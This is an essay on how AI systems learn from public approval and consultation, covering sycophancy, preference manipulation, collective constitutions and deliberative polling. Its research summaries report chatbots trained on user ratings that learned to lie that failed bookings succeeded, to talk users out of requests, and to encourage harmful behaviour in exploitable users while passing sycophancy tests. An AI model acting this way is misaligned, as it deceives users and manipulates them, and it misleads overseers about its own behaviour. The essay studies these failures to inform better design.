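Flattery is hard to catch because the people being flattered say they are satisfied. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But it had done well in automated tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it because users in small trials had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when test and trial results are good.

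OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful in training, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse, though it gave no figures for how much they contributed. In its first statement, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who taps thumbs-up after reading some advice doesn't yet know how the advice will turn out.

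*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) later compared four versions of the same language model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and an ordinary version had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accurate version ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%.

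The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. People rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction, with an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. The ratings didn't differ reliably between the ordinary version and the two agreeable ones, so a developer who relied on them would have little reason to prefer the model that was right 60% of the time to the one that was right 9%.

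People may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its accuracy, because the instructions changed both. The flattery also did no measurable harm in these short tasks. People changed their minds at about the same rate with every version, and in a companion study with 198 people, the emails they wrote were of similar quality across versions.

Longer use of a sycophantic chatbot may make people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used none. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with these interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with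 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people.

In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. If they wanted to feel understood, their approval rose because the chatbot met a preference, but if they wanted sound advice, it may have risen for the wrong reason. A thumbs-up would look the same in both cases. People may not know whether they are getting sound advice or just feeling understood. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research finding that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens.

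### Learning to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used language models to play the users, partly because training on real people in the situations they studied could have been unethical. After each round, they trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then ran another round.

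In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Its ratings rose because users believed they had got what they wanted.

The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip, which left them with no reason to complain about not getting a flight. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

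In a therapy setting, the researchers had only 2% of users reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data.

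The results show that a small group of exploitable users can be enough to teach a chatbot to target them, and that an average rating may hide this. They can't show how common such users are, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions, so the problem isn't confined to simulated people.

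### Meeting a preference or replacing it

An AI that changes what residents want, and then provides it, may end up with residents who are truly satisfied. Whether it has served them depends on which of their preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, wrote this problem down formally. In their model, a person scores each action a using a reward function R that depends on θ, the person's state of mind, and the AI's actions can change θ. One can then add up a person's scores over time in several ways, including these:

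- by initial preferences: the sum of R(aₜ, θ₀)
- by current preferences: the sum of R(aₜ, θₜ)
- by final preferences: the sum of R(aₜ, θ_H)

Here t is the time step, and θ₀ and θ_H are the states of mind at the start and end. The rules give the same answer if preferences never change.

In an invented example, residents want late buses, which are expensive. The AI has two months. It can run late buses in both months, or spend the first month on a campaign that makes residents care about painted shelters and the second painting the shelters. Doing nothing scores 0.

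| One month of | Score from original residents | Score from residents after the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Late buses | 5 | 2 |
| The campaign | −2 | 4 |
| Painted shelters | 0 | 10 |

The best plan depends on whose scores the AI adds up:

| Judged by | Buses, then buses | Campaign, then paint | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 5 + 5 = 10 | −2 + 0 = −2 | Buses |
| Current preferences | 5 + 5 = 10 | −2 + 10 = 8 | Buses |
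| Final preferences | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 10 = 14 | Campaign |

Adding a third month changes which rules favour the campaign. Judged by current preferences, another month of buses brings the bus plan to 15 points, while another month of paint brings the campaign plan to 18. An AI using this rule would therefore run the campaign if it looked three months ahead, but not if it looked only two months ahead.

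The town's monthly poll works like the rule based on current preferences, because residents judge each month by how they feel at the time. Recommender systems that are rewarded for each click as it happens work the same way. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual form of RLHF for chatbots to judging by final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

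In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The AI is scored by the preferences he has at the time, so it loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one. If it can show him at least three, it gains overall by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

Judging by initial preferences can trap people, even though it seems safer. If the AI measured Bob's preferences after his conversion, it would keep him converted, and try to win him back if he changed his mind. The rule can also push people into lives they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant encourages him to become one, and he is miserable, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he wanted that at the start.

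Making the AI look less far ahead does not always help either. A one-month limit would rule out the campaign, but it might encourage clickbait, which gets attention now but reduces trust later. An AI that looked further ahead would take the lost trust into account.

Some changes in preference are welcome, but we can't tell which from the scores alone. Suppose the town's campaign were a month of cycling lessons that residents grumbled about, and the paint were cycle lanes they came to love. Every number in the tables could stay the same, but many people who would object to the campaign would be grateful for the lessons.

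Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards influence that people might reject or is too cautious to be very useful. The most careful of their own proposals lets the AI act only if every version of the person rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule permits the late buses, which the original residents score at 10 and converted residents would score at 4. It forbids the campaign, which the original residents rate below zero. In Bob's case, however, it permits no action at all. The council would also struggle to apply the rule, because it would have to know how residents would feel after a campaign it had never run.

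### How far can an AI move opinion?

There is strong evidence that AI can change people's opinions when told to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, then rated the policy again.

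The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for an average of eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. In another experiment, people gave about 15p more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to the AI than after talking to professional fundraisers.

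When 2,782 people rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline would matter a great deal in a debate about the town's future, but it might matter less for an AI that needs approval once a month, because it could repeat the campaign before each poll. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes and involved paid volunteers, though, so a short message in an app would probably have a smaller effect.

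In these experiments, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade people of a particular position and did not train it on their votes, so the results don't show that an AI trained on votes would learn to change voters' minds. Williams and colleagues come closer to testing this. In one of their settings, which they acknowledge was unrealistic, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave the chatbot higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

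Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI can influence real people when instructed to, and Williams and colleagues show that training on feedback can teach an AI to influence simulated people. A council could reasonably guard against an AI learning from feedback to influence real people, but neither study shows how likely that is.

### Manipulation from outside

People outside the system may also want to change the answers. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) defines manipulation as altering society's combined values to get a result one prefers. Baum identifies three possible targets: standing (who counts), measurement (how a system learns what they value) and aggregation (how it combines those values).

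A bus company that dislikes running late buses could try all three. It could lobby the council to exclude the next village from the poll, ask a loaded question, or draw polling districts that give daytime passengers more weight. GCRI's summary of the paper shows a ballot from the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria, with a larger circle for "yes" than for "no".

Someone could also change the result without tampering with the poll, by changing who lives in the town. If rents near the depot rise until the night-shift workers move away, the next poll will correctly record less demand for late buses. Baum gives the extreme example of someone who kills everyone with opposing values, so that an AI built to follow the values of the living adopts the killer's. He warns that such an AI might even give people an incentive to do this.

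Baum's definition of manipulation includes good manipulation. Campaigners for women's suffrage changed who counted, and ethics teachers change what their students value. So designers need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. Baum argues that they can't get it by asking what society values, because the standard helps determine what society's combined values are. His examples come mostly from human politics, since few AI systems combined the public's values when he wrote, but this argument applies to any system that combines them.

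#### Strategic answers

Individuals can also answer dishonestly to steer the result. Suppose 60 residents rank the late bus first, the crossing second and repairs last, while 40 rank the crossing first, the bus second and repairs last. The council fits a reward model to their comparisons, so an option that wins a larger share of the comparisons scores higher.

| How residents answer | Late bus wins | Crossing wins | Repairs win |
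|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Crossing supporters pretend to like the bus least | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Both sides pretend to like their rival least | 60% | 40% | 50% |

If only the crossing's supporters lie, they overturn the majority's choice. If both sides lie, the bus wins again, but repairs come second even though every resident likes them least. An AI that learned from these answers would wrongly conclude that repairs were a popular compromise.

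Baum cites work dating back to Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s, which shows that under common conditions no voting rule can remove the incentive to vote tactically. How much this matters for RLHF depends on who gives the feedback. A contractor who compares thousands of unrelated answers gains little by lying about any of them, but a taxi firm could gain a great deal by answering a poll dishonestly if it knows the council will train its AI on the results. Williams and colleagues also warn that some users may deliberately reward a chatbot for harmful behaviour.

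### When does persuasion become manipulation?

Politicians also change what people want and then ask for their votes. If a councillor may campaign for a crossing and win an election on it, one could argue that the town's AI should be allowed to campaign too.

This objection is partly right, because a ban on all influence would stop the AI from telling residents how many accidents had happened outside the school. Carroll and colleagues point out that educational assistants and therapy chatbots may exist mainly to influence people. But a councillor faces rivals who can answer back, and voters know that she wants their votes. The town's AI can send each resident a different private message that no opponent can answer, and then choose when to hold the poll. People also object when politicians gain similar control over the count, for example by drawing their own electoral districts.

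One proposed way to separate persuasion from manipulation is disclosure, which lets the AI try to influence people as long as it tells them so. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" lowered people's moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations and made them slightly less likely to say they would use it again.

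The warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible, because the margins of error on some of these results extended beyond 0.15 standard deviations, the researchers' threshold for the smallest effect of interest. Warnings still give people a chance to choose not to use the system, which is a good reason to require them. But a council shouldn't assume that residents who have read a warning are no longer influenced.

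Another proposal is to allow influence that works by giving people reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI seems to meet this standard, since it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but people could not tell which claims were sound. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that the AI had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

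The test therefore has to require that the reasons are true and that people have time to check them. Even true reasons can mislead if the AI leaves out inconvenient ones. The council could check whether the AI passes on facts that lower its approval, such as that the late bus often breaks down. An AI that mentions the breakdowns only when it is proposing to replace the bus is choosing its reasons to win votes.

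Later endorsement is the least reliable test on its own, because the AI's influence can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Once converted, Bob would be glad that the AI had shown him conspiracy theories, and residents who had come to love the shelters would thank it for the campaign. Asking people beforehand as well would help, because it takes their earlier preferences into account. Residents might agree to receive the accident figures but refuse private messages designed to change their minds. Someone other than the AI should ask the questions and choose their wording and timing.

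## Does slower consultation give a better guide than a quick vote?

The council could have someone else consult residents and turn their answers into rules for the AI, instead of letting the AI run its own poll. Two AI companies have tried this, each collecting quick votes or rankings from about 1,000 people. Other researchers have used interviews, drafting and group discussion, which give people more chance to work out what they think.

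### From a public vote to a chatbot's rules

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 people used Polis, a website where participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast an average of 34 votes each and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Participants saw instructions and answers to common questions, but no examples of how a chatbot would behave under a given rule, and they could not discuss the statements with one another.

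Three of the statements asked for AI to be accessible to people with disabilities or understanding towards them. The table shows what happened to these statements on the way from the website into a model.

| Step | The disability statements | What the organisers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Participants submitted them | To admit only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI |
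| Moderating | All three stayed in | Which statements were duplicates, off-topic or technically impossible |
| Selecting | They passed the agreement threshold | To keep 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution |
| Merging | Three statements became one | To count a repeated idea only once |
| Rewording | The result became an instruction to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible" to disabled people | To change the public's wording as little as possible |
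| Training | A model used the instruction to pick the better of two answers | Which questions to train on, and how much weight to give harmlessness |

The last step uses Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles. A second model compares pairs of answers against a principle, and its choices replace the human ratings used in RLHF.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. They then tested both for stereotypes, partly with questions that don't contain enough information to answer. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

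Huang and colleagues suggest that the disability principle may explain this, but Anthropic's post about the same project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that bias about physical appearance also fell especially far, so the cause could be something more general in the constitution. To isolate the principle's effect, the researchers would have had to train a third model without it. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. Anthropic also reused the training questions it had for its own constitution, and later called this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those questions.

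#### Which statements got in

Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, one almost twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Statements needed a score of about 0.723. With invented levels of agreement, the rule works like this:

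| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone together | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 | Left out |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That is not quite fair, because the more popular statement loses in this example. But the formula protects only groups that are large enough and vote similarly enough for the software to find them. Disabled participants spread across both groups would have had no such protection if the others had voted against them.

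Chance probably also decided whether some statements near the threshold were included. If the votes were spread evenly across the 275 statements, each received about 140, with roughly 50 from the smaller group. An agreement rate of 85% among 50 people has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, and they hope that public input could bring people together across party lines. Part of the agreement probably comes from how general the statements were. Under the finished constitution, the model should prefer the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "as smart as possible", which few people would oppose. The researchers had also supplied two more pointed statements as examples, one that the AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither won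 enough support across the two groups, so the constitution doesn't settle which should come first. The researchers also gave the model no guidance on what to do when principles conflict, so it has to resolve both kinds of disagreement without help from the public.

Moderation also excluded some difficult questions. The organisers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot could not report anything. Some AI systems can now send emails, so a council consulting residents would have good reason to put that statement to a vote.

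#### What changed in the model

When the two models answered questions from opinion surveys, the public's model matched the answers of Americans in every political group less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the model was doing what the public had asked for, which was to be impartial rather than to share its politics. A developer who judged the consultation by how closely the model's opinions matched the public's would have wrongly concluded that it had failed.

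The public's model was more likely to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers wrote such questions to bring out differences between the models, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would notice any. People who compared the models' answers found the two models about equally helpful. The paper reports a barely significant difference in harmlessness, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons, but Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

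Nobody voted on how much weight to give the harmlessness data, but that decision had a very visible effect. Early versions of both models put so much emphasis on harmlessness that they might reply to "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by reducing the weight. Similarly, if a town's residents chose an AI's principles and an engineer then set the balance between them, the engineer's choice could visibly change how the AI behaved.

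### Ranking behaviour instead of rules

Two years later, OpenAI asked people to judge examples of behaviour, so they didn't have to vote on rules whose effects they couldn't picture. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people might disagree about the right response. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.

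To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is weak evidence that people agree with the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's earlier training.

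OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a language model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

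Then OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, so the public's role was only advisory. According to the news site LLMBase, the company declined to allow tailored political content and deferred a change on erotica, although participants had supported both. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution, since people had judged one conversation at a time. Someone may see no harm in a chatbot writing one persuasive message for one voter, but object to a system that writes ten million. OpenAI also never asked participants whether the finished proposals matched what they had meant, and it did not report testing whether the changes altered its models' behaviour.

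Neither company seems to have published another round on this scale in 2026, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continued investment in collective alignment. Anthropic published a new 84-page constitution for Claude in January 2026 after consulting more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had been open that the document was not a constitution in the sense of "flowing from the governed" (Harvard Gazette, *One effort to safeguard humanity*, 2026). In the same article, Anthropic's Neerav Kingsland admitted that Claude does not always follow its constitution, so even a rule that came straight from the public would need testing in use.

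### Asking for the value behind an answer

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman applied the idea of a thick model of value and tried to find the values behind people's answers. They had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion.

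In the town, Ruth might tell the chatbot that she wants the AI to fund a late bus. The chatbot asks what she pays attention to when she thinks about buses, then writes a short card about people getting home safely from night shifts, which she can correct. Other residents then read a story about somebody who used to think only about keeping costs down and came to think about night workers as well. They judge whether that person has become wiser. Many such judgements form a "moral graph", a network in which arrows point from one value to another that participants consider wiser in that situation.

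About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't been judged the wisest. In the abortion case, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose towards the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. Their views could easily have been lost in a simple count of first choices.

The results are encouraging evidence that people will accept such a process, but weaker evidence that its answers are wise. A language model wrote the stories, and a well-told story can make almost any change of mind look like progress. The study built the graph but did not train a model on it, so the graph's effect on an AI's behaviour remained untested.

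### Drafting a statement together

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" helps a small group write a statement that its members can support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in Britain and published the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The research involved 5,734 people.

Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

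This is a simulated ballot, with the useful addition that people see the result and can object before it becomes final. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Their views also tended to move closer together. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

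Members never spoke to one another, though, and the system did not check facts. If everyone in the town wrongly believed that route 4 still went to the hospital, the system could produce a clear and popular statement in favour of adding buses to that route.

#### Similar words, opposite views

When thousands of people write down their opinions, organisers need software to find out who agrees with whom. A common method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings are close together. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested whether this closeness shows agreement, using data from 1,462 people who had written an opinion and also voted on or rated other people's statements.

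For each person, the researchers took two statements that the person had rated differently and tested whether four widely used embedding models placed the higher-rated one closer to what that person had written. The models did so 58% to 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

They then made the task harder by having a language model rewrite people's opinions. One version kept the opinion but changed the words, and the other kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. The embedding models picked the version that agreed with the original only 6% to 48% of the time. In one example, a model placed a statement that something should be "legal" closer to an almost identical statement that said "illegal" than to a paraphrase of the same view.

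The low scores on these rewrites show that much of the models' success on ordinary data depended on the tendency of people who agree to use similar words. Similar wording is a poor basis for deciding who supports what in a town where both sides of an argument talk about "safety". The scores don't show how often real systems go wrong, because the rewrites were designed to fool the models.

Training on such rewrites raised the best model's accuracy on the real data from 65% to 69%. Adjusting the embeddings with some participants' actual votes on the same topic raised it to 78%. So votes are still valuable even when people can write as much as they like, and organisers can use them to check what the software has inferred from the text. Blair and colleagues think embeddings could help with tasks like putting people with different views in the same discussion group, but advise against using them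 for binding decisions.

The finding also casts some doubt on one result about the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to argue that successful statements included dissenting voices while respecting the majority. A statement could borrow a minority's words without supporting what the minority wanted, so asking the dissenters would be safer. The Anthropic project avoided this problem when it sorted people into groups, because Polis used their votes and ignored their wording.

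### Learning and discussing before answering

Deliberative polling goes further by giving people information and a chance to talk. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, send participants balanced briefing material, and bring them together in small moderated groups. Participants question experts who disagree with one another, then take the same survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s.

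In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to deliberate about AI chatbots. Afterwards, most accepted that chatbots could behave in a humanlike way and use past conversations to improve their answers, provided that users were told. That condition makes the result much more useful to anyone writing a rule, and a quick vote would probably have missed it.

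Deliberative polls on ordinary politics provide a larger body of evidence on how much people change their minds. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing five national issues. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats also moved away from some of their party's more expensive proposals. Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with a control group that had not deliberated, and concluded in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that the event had caused large changes.

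### Is a changed opinion a better one?

Suppose the council invites Ruth to a weekend like this, and she arrives wanting a late bus and leaves wanting a crossing. She may have learned how many accidents there have been outside the school, or she may have grown tired of arguing with the others at her table, who all wanted the crossing. The second survey would record the same change in either case.

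The council can partly separate these explanations by asking factual questions before and after the weekend. If support for the crossing rose mainly among people who had learned the accident figures, information probably contributed. If it rose just as much among people who still got the figures wrong, social pressure or a persuasive speaker is a more likely explanation. Neither result would prove that the crossing was the right choice, because someone who knows every figure can still care more about night workers.

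Asking again a few months later would also help, because the effect of persuasion can fade, as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. An opinion that Ruth still holds in the spring, and can explain, is more likely to be her considered preference than one she held on Sunday afternoon.

Convergence is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because a group can agree after hearing the same misleading briefing as well as after finding a good compromise. Organisers choose the experts, the options and the order of the agenda, and they often have an interest in the result. Meta, for instance, makes the kind of chatbots its participants discussed. The usual safeguard is to have people from opposing sides approve the briefing material. A more demanding safeguard would be to run the weekend twice with different organisers, and to trust a change of opinion more if it happened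 both times.

Even so, deliberation has an advantage over the town's monthly poll. Ruth's mistake about route 4 would probably come up in an hour's conversation with people who use the bus, whereas she could tap "approve" for years without discovering it. But a weekend of discussion would be a waste of time on a question where people already know the facts and have made up their minds, such as whether they like the colour of the buses.

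#### Who takes part, and who doesn't

Slow consultation usually reaches fewer people. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, more than five times that of the town's poll, so on a close question the majority in the sample could easily differ from the majority in the town.

Drop-out can distort the result more than small numbers do. If supporters of a late bus are twice as likely as opponents to give up a weekend, an evenly divided town will send two supporters for every opponent. Paying people and arranging childcare would help, and organisers can also choose a group of volunteers that matches the town in age, income and district. But this matching won't correct for people who enjoy meetings being more likely to volunteer.

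Short online exercises also leave people out. Anthropic excluded people who hadn't heard much about generative AI, because some participants in trials without this filter had sent in nonsense. OpenAI's participants all had to read English. The people left out may well use chatbots later, or live with decisions made with the help of chatbots.

Successful deliberation also creates a problem, because participants learn things that the rest of the public doesn't know. A citizens' assembly in British Columbia spent most of 2004 studying voting systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7 (95%). When the whole province voted the following year, 58% were in favour, just short of the 60% needed. The assembly's vote may have been better informed, but it was a poor forecast of the public vote.

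A council could make use of this difference by having an assembly work out a few good options and publish its reasons for preferring one, before the town votes. The vote would show whether the reasons persuaded people who hadn't spent a weekend on them, but whether the result authorises an AI to act is a separate question.

### Permanent bodies for AI

Two proposals from 2026 would give citizens a lasting role in decisions about AI. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, serving for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three AI constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and large public petitions, and a company would have to train its model on one of the three to win federal contracts. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang,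 Taiwan's former digital minister, argues for a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of AI development. The essay compares the race between companies and countries to a hunt in which everyone would do best by cooperating but will give up if they expect others to. An assembly that all sides trusted could help to reassure them. Frazier's council would have more time to learn than participants in the studies above, but government and industry experts would write its training material and a government agency would vet the submissions, so organisers could shape the choice before members made it. Many people also couldn't leave their work or families for that long. Landemore's assembly would face a harder problem, because a government that fears its rival is cheating needs evidence from inspections, which citizens' judgement can't supply, however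 sincere and representative it is.

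## When is a short consultation enough for an AI to act?

A town can't hold a citizens' assembly every time it considers running a bus ten minutes later, so its AI will usually have to rely on a quicker consultation. Before acting on the result, the AI needs enough evidence that residents would want the action after thinking it over, and enough authority to take it.

### How sure does the AI have to be?

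The evidence an AI needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that residents, as a group, would want the action on reflection. Let B be the gain if they would and L the loss if they wouldn't, both compared with leaving things as they are. The expected gain from acting is

p × B − (1 − p) × L

This is positive, and the AI has enough evidence to act, when

p > L / (B + L)

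| Loss if unwanted (L), when the gain (B) is 1 | The AI should act if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |

An approval share is different from p. If 80% of a large random sample approve of a late-night bus when asked a fair question, p may be close to 100%, because a majority almost certainly wants it. If the 80% came from an app that showed a cheerful photograph beside the plan, p might be little more than 50%.

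Someone other than the AI should set B and L. An AI that sets its own L can justify almost any action by deciding that mistakes do little harm. The formula also adds up gains and losses across people, so a plan can pass even if it gives thousands of residents a small benefit and ruins one of them. The council needs separate rules to protect that person.

A larger sample raises p only up to a point, because more answers can't correct biased wording. Suppose 52% of a random sample of 3,000 residents support a late bus. If the question was fair and people would stand by their answers, p, the chance that a majority wants the bus, is about 99%. But suppose the council sees a one-in-four chance that the wording added five points to support. True support would then be about 47%, and allowing for that possibility lowers p to about 74%. If 3 million people had answered and 52% had supported the bus,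 p would still be only 75%.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, if voters judge independently and are right more often than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a misleading question makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

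### When is it worth asking again?

A second consultation is worth running only if its answer could change what the AI does. Suppose B is 1, L is 4 and p is 75%, which is below the 80% threshold, so the AI should leave things alone. The council could commission a better-worded survey that gives the right answer 90% of the time. A "no" would lower p to 25% and the AI would still leave things alone, but a "yes" would raise p to about 96% and the AI would act.

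The survey leads to a wanted action 67.5% of the time and an unwanted one 2.5% of the time, so its value is

0.675 × 1 − 0.025 × 4 = 0.575

If a gain of 1 is worth £10,000 to the town, the council should pay up to £5,750 for the survey, less whatever residents lose by waiting. Repeating the original question would be worth almost nothing, because any bias in its wording would produce the same result again.

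Now suppose the mistake would do little harm, with L at 0.25. The AI should act at 75%, and it should still act after a "no" from the survey, which would lower that to 25%, because the threshold is 20%. The survey can't change the decision, so the council shouldn't pay for it. The council could learn more by running the bus for two months and counting the passengers.

If residents waver because they haven't seen the accident figures, the council should show them the figures before asking again.

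### Forty questions about hearts

The best evidence that a short consultation can be enough comes from heart transplantation. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people how the United States should allocate donated hearts. Participants compared the results of two whole allocation systems, whereas participants in earlier studies usually chose which of two patients should come first.

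One option might give recipients more years of life and save more people on the waiting list, but provide fewer transplants to patients from poor areas. Participants could choose either option or say that the two were too close to call. The options differed on six outcomes, and the method assumed that each person values a system by a weighted sum of them:

utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Here each x is how well the system does on one outcome, and each w is how much the person cares about it. Every answer rules out some sets of weights. A program first chose questions that cut through the middle of the remaining range, then compared the sets that were left until it had a close estimate. This took an average of 39.8 questions per person, with a range of 17 to 74.

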